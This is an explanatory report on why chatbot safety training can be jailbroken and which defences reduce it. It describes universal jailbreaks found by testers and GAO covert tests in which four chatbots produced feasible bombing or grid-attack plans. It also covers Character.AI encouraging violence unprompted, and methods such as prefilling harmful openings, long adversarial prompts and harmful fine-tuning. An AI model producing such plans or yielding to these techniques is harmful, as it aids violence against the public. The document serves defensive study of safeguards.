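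OpenAI also searched for universal jailbreaks, attacks that work across many forbidden requests. The search used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a type of AI chip, or about 80 years of nonstop use of one chip. OpenAI plans to keep running automated attacks on the models after release and to retest them whenever someone reports a new jailbreak.

### How much effort a break takes

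The UK AI Security Institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, so it records how long its experts take to find one rather than a simple pass or fail. For two leading systems released six months apart, the time needed to get answers on biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours. The experts used an already public weakness against the first system but had to develop a new attack for the second, which the institute expects would take a novice far longer.

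A 40-fold increase in effort is a large gain even though both systems eventually failed. Many people will give up well before seven hours, and a longer attack gives the company more time to notice and suspend the account.

The gain doesn't extend to every subject. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk on the institute's work, describes a model that took about five hours to break on biological misuse but about 10 minutes on other kinds of harmful request. Some safeguards, such as extra monitoring models, may cover just one subject. The institute also found that some systems answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak. Neither source gives a time for insults or hate speech, but the seven-hour figure is a poor guide to how long a user would need to get a racist joke.

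More capable models weren't reliably harder to attack. Using attacks from a public competition, the UK AI Security Institute found that differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted. Anthropic's 2022 result came from comparing different sizes of the same model, all trained the same way. For models from different companies, the institute thinks the effort spent on safeguards matters most.

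Newer models can still fail completely on a subject with strong safeguards. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards. The jailbreak produced forbidden content for every malicious request OpenAI had supplied.

FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would spend to find a jailbreak method that worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. Its software combined known jailbreak techniques into many attacks and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four models. For an attacker using the same software, the estimated cost for Grok 4.5 was $58 across all the subjects tested and $24 for cyberattacks alone. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it was less than $300. FAR.AI found no such method for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding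 one would probably cost more than $14,000.

These results are consistent with the institute's finding that every system breaks. FAR.AI recombined known techniques, whereas the institute's experts could invent new ones. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI describes its figures as optimistic because they assume a low-effort attacker. For some models, expert help increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold.

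A user refused by one chatbot can also try another. If all four gave equally useful answers, an attacker who didn't care which one they used would pay $58, however well the strongest two resisted attacks.

### GAO's covert tests

GAO tested the four chatbots as the public used them, with all their safeguards in place. According to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026), the agency picked the most widely used chatbots and randomly assigned two to receive requests about a bombing and two to receive requests about an attack on the electrical grid.

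All four produced a plan in less than 12 hours. GAO judged the plans feasible after research, surveillance and interviews with experts. Each chatbot's safeguards at some point refused a request, removed information or suspended the account, but the investigators got around them with common techniques. GAO had warned in its *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) that no current generative AI system was immune to misuse.

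Four successes in four tests are weak evidence of the average success rate, especially as each chatbot faced only one scenario, but one success per chatbot is enough to show that a determined user can get it to break its rules. It is harder to tell how much the chatbots helped. GAO acknowledges that the information wasn't new and says that the chatbots helped by turning it into a plan within hours instead of weeks or months.

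Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026) reports that the companies disputed that contribution, objecting that GAO had no control group to show what someone could have found with a search engine. This is a fair criticism of any conclusion about added danger, but it doesn't affect the finding that the safeguards failed. The companies also said they had strengthened their protections since the tests in May. Grok's developer pointed out that GAO had used a paid American account, which the developer treats as lower risk and moderates differently.

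Safeguards can also act too late. In the tests, one company locked GAO's account only after its chatbot had provided the information. A late suspension is more useful against toxic speech, because it can still stop someone from generating abuse in bulk after the first few messages get through.

IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* describes a test, published in March 2026, in which the campaign group Centre for Countering Digital Hate and the broadcaster CNN posed as 13-year-olds on ten popular chatbots. Across more than 700 responses, eight of the ten chatbots helped plan violent attacks. In seven cases, Character.AI, a service where people talk to fictional characters, encouraged violence, including against public figures, without being asked.

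## Why determined users still succeed and what reduces it

Sparrow and the commercial chatbots in these tests had all gone through safety training, but attackers still got forbidden output from them. One likely reason is that this training teaches a model to avoid toxic text but doesn't remove its ability to write it.

### What preference training changes inside a model

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked for this ability in GPT-2 medium, a model with 355 million parameters. GPT-2 represents each token as a vector, here a list of 1,024 numbers, and passes it through 24 layers with 4,096 neurons each. A neuron compares the incoming vector x with a stored pattern, its key k. Depending on how well they match, it adds some amount of a second stored vector, its value v:

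contribution of one neuron = m × v, where m = f(k · x)

The function f leaves large positive matches almost unchanged and turns negative ones into numbers close to zero.

The researchers trained a simple classifier on GPT-2's internal vectors for about 560,000 online comments, which people had labelled toxic or not. It identified toxic comments with 94% accuracy. They found the 128 neurons whose values pointed closest to the classifier's toxicity direction. One of these neurons makes words such as "idiots", "stupid" and "smug" more likely. Subtracting another neuron's values from the model's last layer reduced the average toxicity score of the model's continuations from 0.453 to 0.305.

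Next they trained GPT-2 with DPO on pairs of continuations, one ordinary and one that PPLM had steered towards toxicity. The score fell to 0.208, yet the toxic neurons had hardly changed. Their stored vectors kept almost the same directions, with a similarity above 0.99 (1 is identical). Instead, many earlier neurons had each changed very slightly, and together these changes moved the incoming vector away from the toxic neurons' keys.

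Suppose a toxic neuron's match with the incoming vector is 0.5, so it adds about 0.35 times its value. If 3,000 earlier neurons each lower the match by 0.0002, the match falls to −0.1 and the neuron adds about −0.05 times its value. An insult becomes less likely, although no single neuron has changed noticeably.

To check that the model could still produce toxic text after DPO, the researchers made seven of the toxic neurons easier to trigger. The toxicity score rose to 0.458, slightly above that of the original model. They suspect that DPO's changes to the model were so small and scattered because its formula includes a KL penalty.

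Users of an online chatbot can't edit its neurons, but their words affect the vectors that reach those neurons. An unusual request might produce a vector that the shift learned in training doesn't move far enough. This is a plausible explanation of jailbreaks, but Lee's team tested it only by editing the model, not by attacking it with prompts.

### Whether this holds in larger models

Yang, Sondej and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT-2 and three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024). DPO again left the neurons' stored values almost unchanged. The researchers then set the activity of the 256 most toxic neurons in each original model to its level after DPO training. If lower activity in toxic neurons explained the whole effect, this change alone should have reduced toxicity as much as DPO did.

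| Model | Toxicity before DPO | After DPO | Share of the drop explained by toxic neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 24% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 2% |

Most of the drop came from small changes in activity across all the neurons. Just over half of them shifted away from toxicity and the rest towards it, for a net reduction. So training leaves toxic neurons in place in these larger models too, but avoiding those neurons is only a small part of how DPO works.

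Both studies used models that continue text and trained them with DPO. The kind of reinforcement learning used for Sparrow might change a model differently. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) found that even closely related preference-training methods had different effects on a model's internal activity.

In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied safety-trained chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They looked for weights (individual parameters) that contributed to harmful replies but mattered little for ordinary ones, and set them to zero. Removing about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in an 8-billion-parameter model, greatly reduced harmful replies, even under jailbreaks. Weights identified from malware requests also mattered for hate speech.

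These weights were much harder to separate from useful ones in models without safety training. In OLMo, an open model whose developers publish versions from each stage of training, the separation became clearer after preference training. Safety training therefore seems to reorganise a large model more than the GPT-2 results suggest. It still doesn't remove the ability to produce harmful replies, since the weights that support them remain in the finished chatbot.

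Removing those weights isn't a complete solution either. The edited models refused more harmless requests, including questions about personal finance, and further training on harmful examples largely restored the harmful replies. *The Alignment Veto* (Zahraei, Tur and colleagues, 2025) also found more suppression than erasure when it compared 26 models' answers about cultural values with survey data. When a model refused a question, its internal probabilities often matched people's answers better than its freely written replies did.

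### Safety in the first few words

Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter chat model began 96.1% of its replies to 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue that safety training mainly teaches a model to open this way and has much less effect on later words.

To measure this, they paired each instruction with a harmful answer written by another model. They fed these answers, one token at a time, to the chat model and to the base model Meta had made it from. At each token, they calculated the KL divergence between the two models' probabilities for the next token. The divergence was high for the first few tokens and much lower after that. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model tended to continue it much as the base model would.

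When the researchers began the base model's replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share that were harmful also fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. A developer who tests a model only with ordinary harmful requests could therefore mistake a change in its opening words for a much deeper change.

A little arithmetic shows how training can take this shortcut:

probability of a harmful reply = probability of its opening × probability of the rest, given that opening

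If a chatbot starts a harmful reply with probability 0.5 and, once it has started, completes it with probability 0.9, the full reply has a probability of 0.45. Training can cut this to 0.0009 by reducing the probability of starting to 0.001 and leaving the probability of completing at 0.9. Further reinforcement learning then does little to lower the second probability, because it scores only replies that the chatbot writes, and a chatbot that nearly always refuses at once rarely writes the later part of a harmful answer. Example replies written by people also lack refusals that come partway through, because people don't naturally start a harmful answer and then refuse.

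Qi's team created such examples artificially. They took 256 harmful instructions, each with a harmful answer and a refusal, and trained the chat model to produce the refusal. Half the time it had to refuse from the start, and half the time after 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. They also trained it on ordinary questions paired with its own earlier answers, to keep it useful. The table gives the share of harmful replies under different kinds of attack.

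| Test | Original chat model | After the extra training |
|---|---|---|
| Reply has gone wrong for 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Reply has gone wrong for 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Computer-generated attack text | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Repeated random sampling | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model did slightly worse on a test of general helpfulness, in which a judge preferred its answers to those of a reference model 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%. Computer-generated attacks still worked on nearly one request in five.

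Newer methods also aim to affect more of the reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) divides preference training into stages, and reports that this suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly as standard DPO. The gain was almost as large between the 20th and 100th tokens. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that signs of harm in a model's internal activity become clearer as a harmful reply gets longer, even if the model keeps writing. A safeguard can use those signs to stop the reply.

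This explanation works best for requests that a chatbot should refuse outright, such as one for a page of racist jokes. It is less useful for the request about the untidy flatmate, which the chatbot should answer. An insult could still appear several sentences in, so training has to influence the whole reply, not only its opening words.

### A theorem about long prompts

In theory, training with a KL penalty can make a toxic reply very rare but never impossible, because it only multiplies the reply's starting probability by a positive number. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues proved in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) that, under certain assumptions, a suitable prompt can make such rare behaviour common.

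They score behaviour from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) and make three assumptions:

1. The model is a mixture of a badly behaved part, with weight α, and a well-behaved part, with weight 1 − α. The weight α can be tiny but not zero.
2. The badly behaved part has a negative average score after every possible prompt.
3. The parts differ enough to tell apart. For each new sentence written by the bad part, the logarithm of its probability under the bad part exceeds that under the good part by more than some fixed amount d, on average.

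The proof treats the prompt as evidence about which part is writing. Each sentence typical of the bad part multiplies the odds in its favour by roughly e^d, so after n sentences:

odds of the bad part ≈ α ÷ (1 − α) × e^(d × n)

Suppose the bad part has a weight of one in a billion and d is 5. After three sentences its share is still only about 0.3%, but after four it is 33% and after five it is 99%. If training makes the bad part a thousand times rarer, the attacker needs only about 1.4 more sentences, because the required length grows with the logarithm of 1 ÷ α. The full theorem gives a sufficient length of:

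n = [ln(1 ÷ α) + ln(1 ÷ ε) + ln 4] ÷ d

ε is how far the model's average score may remain above the limit assumed for the bad part. Reranking doesn't help much either, because choosing the best of N replies adds only ln N ÷ d to this length, which is about 0.4 sentences for Sparrow's eight replies if d is 5.

The researchers tried this on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. They couldn't extract a badly behaved part from it, so they instead used a copy trained to behave disagreeably. With prompts of the kind described in the proof, the chat model's behaviour deteriorated after about three sentences, and a protective instruction at the start delayed this by about one sentence. Their estimate of d was about five times higher for the chat model than for its base model. From this they conjecture that RLHF may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to bring out with the right prompt.

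The theorem depends heavily on its assumptions. Any probability distribution can be split into two parts, but the second assumption requires one part to behave badly on average whatever the user writes. A real chatbot might become more careful as a conversation turns abusive, in which case it may have no such part. The disagreeable copy shows that the predicted pattern can occur, but not that Llama 2 contains a similar part. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that the model could be divided in other ways.

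The result also applies only to a model with fixed weights and no safeguards around it. The researchers point out that a limit on prompt length could block the attack. A filter could also block it, and can reject every sampled reply, whereas reranking always shows the user one of them.

### What later training undoes

Developers often continue training a chatbot after its safety training, for example to make it better at summarising. This can weaken its safety even when the new training data is harmless, though it doesn't always. Qi and colleagues measured the effect on two chat models. Llama 2 at first gave harmful replies to 1.5% of harmful requests. This rose to 23.4% after training on summaries of conversations, 15.4% after training on database queries, and only 3.3% after training on mathematics problems. Google's Gemma stayed below 3% in all three cases.

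Training on a small set of deliberately harmful examples did much more damage, raising the rate above 80% in both models. The largest changes were again in the first few tokens. When the researchers penalised changes to the first five tokens, Llama 2's rate after the harmful training fell from 88.9% to 4.6%. The same penalty kept the rate after the summarising training at 3.2% and barely affected the summaries. But it made the model worse at learning mathematics, lowering its score from 41.7% to 37.4%.

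Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, got a more encouraging result with agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. He trained four open-weight models with DPO, first for safety and then for helpfulness, and tested them on simulated tasks such as updating a patient's medication. He measured how much of the safety gain remained:

persistence = (safety after both − safety after helpfulness only) ÷ (safety after safety only − safety after helpfulness only)

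If safety scores were 2.3 after both kinds of training, 1.3 after helpfulness training only and 2.5 after safety training only, persistence would be (2.3 − 1.3) ÷ (2.5 − 1.3), or 83%, close to Plaut's average of 84%. The table shows why his result doesn't contradict Qi's.

| | Qi and colleagues | Plaut |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Chatbots | Agents with simulated tools |
| Main safety failure | Complying with a harmful request | Taking a risky action on a legitimate request |
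| Source of the safe behaviour | The developer's own training | Plaut's training, because the original models acted unsafely |
| Later training | Imitating harmful or ordinary examples | Choosing the more helpful of two attempts |

In Plaut's tasks, a safe agent typically checks a detail or asks the user before acting. This is often helpful too, so training for helpfulness is less likely to remove it. But when a user asks a chatbot for racist jokes, the safe response is to refuse, which directly conflicts with following the instruction.

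Plaut also used a penalty for drifting from the safety-trained model. He argues that it doesn't explain the persistence, since the safety training had the same kind of penalty and still changed the models a lot. But he hasn't ruled out that his helpfulness training was weak. When he reversed the order, only 4% to 11% of the helpfulness gain remained after safety training, which would fit that explanation. Safety and helpfulness also moved in opposite directions across all his training runs, and none of the models learned to do well on both.

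Neither study measured insults, so a developer should test for toxic output again after each later stage of training. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) includes this kind of check. It suppresses a known bad behaviour, continues training the model on 6,000 examples of reasoning, and tests at intervals whether the behaviour has returned.

### Training on new attacks

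The most direct response to a successful attack is to add it to the training data. Sparrow's developers did this with raters' conversations, and OpenAI now also uses models trained to write attacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

A model might do well on fixed tests by memorising the attacks it saw in training. To check for this, OpenAI took half the prompts in its fixed tests from an attacking model that it had kept out of training. Astra also did better than earlier models against attackers that adapted over several turns and differed considerably from those used in training. The comparison on the fixed tests is still biased towards Astra, because OpenAI chose prompts designed to defeat its earlier models.

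Training on attacks can make a chatbot refuse too much, but a drop in needless refusals can also come with a rise in unsafe replies. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added training data on biology requests that earlier models had wrongly refused or answered. Refusals of harmless biology requests fell from 8.3% with GPT-5.5 to 1.1% with Sol, while unsafe replies to the most serious requests rose from 4.2% to 5.7%. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from accounts the company considers high-risk, which limits the effect of the added refusals on other users.

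Reasoning about written rules before answering also helps, as OpenAI found when it compared o1 with GPT-4o. The model can consider what the user wants before it writes its opening words, which seem to matter a lot. But a model can still reason incorrectly, and neither method guarantees that the next attack will fail.

### Classifiers around the model

Developers therefore add safeguards that can stop a reply after the model has started writing it. In GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, OpenAI uses activation classifiers, which monitor the model's internal activity. If that activity suggests that harmful text is coming, the system pauses the reply while a separate check examines it, then blocks it or lets it continue. This approach relies on internal signs of harm that can appear even when the model's training fails to prevent a harmful reply.

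OpenAI also scans conversations in two stages. A fast classifier flags biology, chemistry or cybersecurity content, and a slower reasoning model then checks whether the reply breaks the rules. On difficult test cases, the full system caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology content and 80.6% of the high-risk cybersecurity content.

The safeguards greatly weakened one strong attack. OpenAI's automated search found a jailbreak that got Sol to complete 83.0% of a set of cybersecurity tasks without safeguards. Sol completed 10.0% with the safeguards on, and none after OpenAI strengthened them against this attack. But the UK AI Security Institute still found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing, often within hours, and it expects to find more. Unlike ordinary attackers, its testers could see the safety model's reasoning and the exact wording of its policy.

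OpenAI says that Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, and that this can inconvenience people with legitimate requests. The company lets users retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic reduced the computing costs and refusals caused by its classifiers against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its earlier system checked requests and replies separately, added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of real traffic. The researchers replaced it with a classifier that reads each reply together with the request, which makes disguised content easier to recognise. They found two serious weaknesses in 226,000 test queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the old system. The new rate is about half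 the old one, but if the two systems were equally strong, the new one would still do this well by chance about a quarter of the time.

The new classifier took 50% more computation to run than the old system, so the researchers put a smaller one in front of it, which checked everything and passed on about a tenth of the traffic. They later replaced this first classifier with a probe, a very small classifier that reuses the chatbot's internal activity and needs almost no extra computation. The final system used less than a fortieth of the computation of the single classifier and flagged 0.05% of real traffic. In over 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody found a method that got detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions.

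These figures don't cover insults or hate speech, which may be harder to filter. A classifier would probably block the football moderator's translation if it checked only the reply, but it might distinguish the translation from new abuse if it also checked the request.

### Why one layer isn't enough

The trained model and the classifiers protect against each other's mistakes only if they make different ones. Suppose a model refuses 90% of attacks and a classifier catches 80% of harmful replies. If their mistakes are independent, 2% of attacks succeed. If attacks that fool the model also tend to fool the classifier, and it catches only half of the replies that get past the model, 5% succeed. OpenAI trains its model to refuse dangerous biology requests and trains its classifiers separately, so that the two are less likely to fail on the same attacks.

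Account measures such as suspension can limit how many times a user tries, which refusals and filters alone cannot do. If users succeed in 8% of conversations, as they did with Sparrow, suspending an account after five independent attempts would limit the user's chance of succeeding at least once to 34%. Suspension works less well when people can easily open new accounts, and it can also affect people with a good reason for their requests, such as researchers studying abuse.

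OpenAI argues for layered safeguards partly because it expects someone planning a serious attack to need help at many steps, each of which gives the safeguards another chance to work. It therefore worries less about a single dangerous reply than about repeated ones. But a person who wants one cruel message needs only one reply, so preventing it depends more on the model's own behavior.

Safety training is often the only protection an open-weight model has. Anyone who downloads the model can run it without filters or account checks, and can also train it further until much of the safe behaviour is gone.
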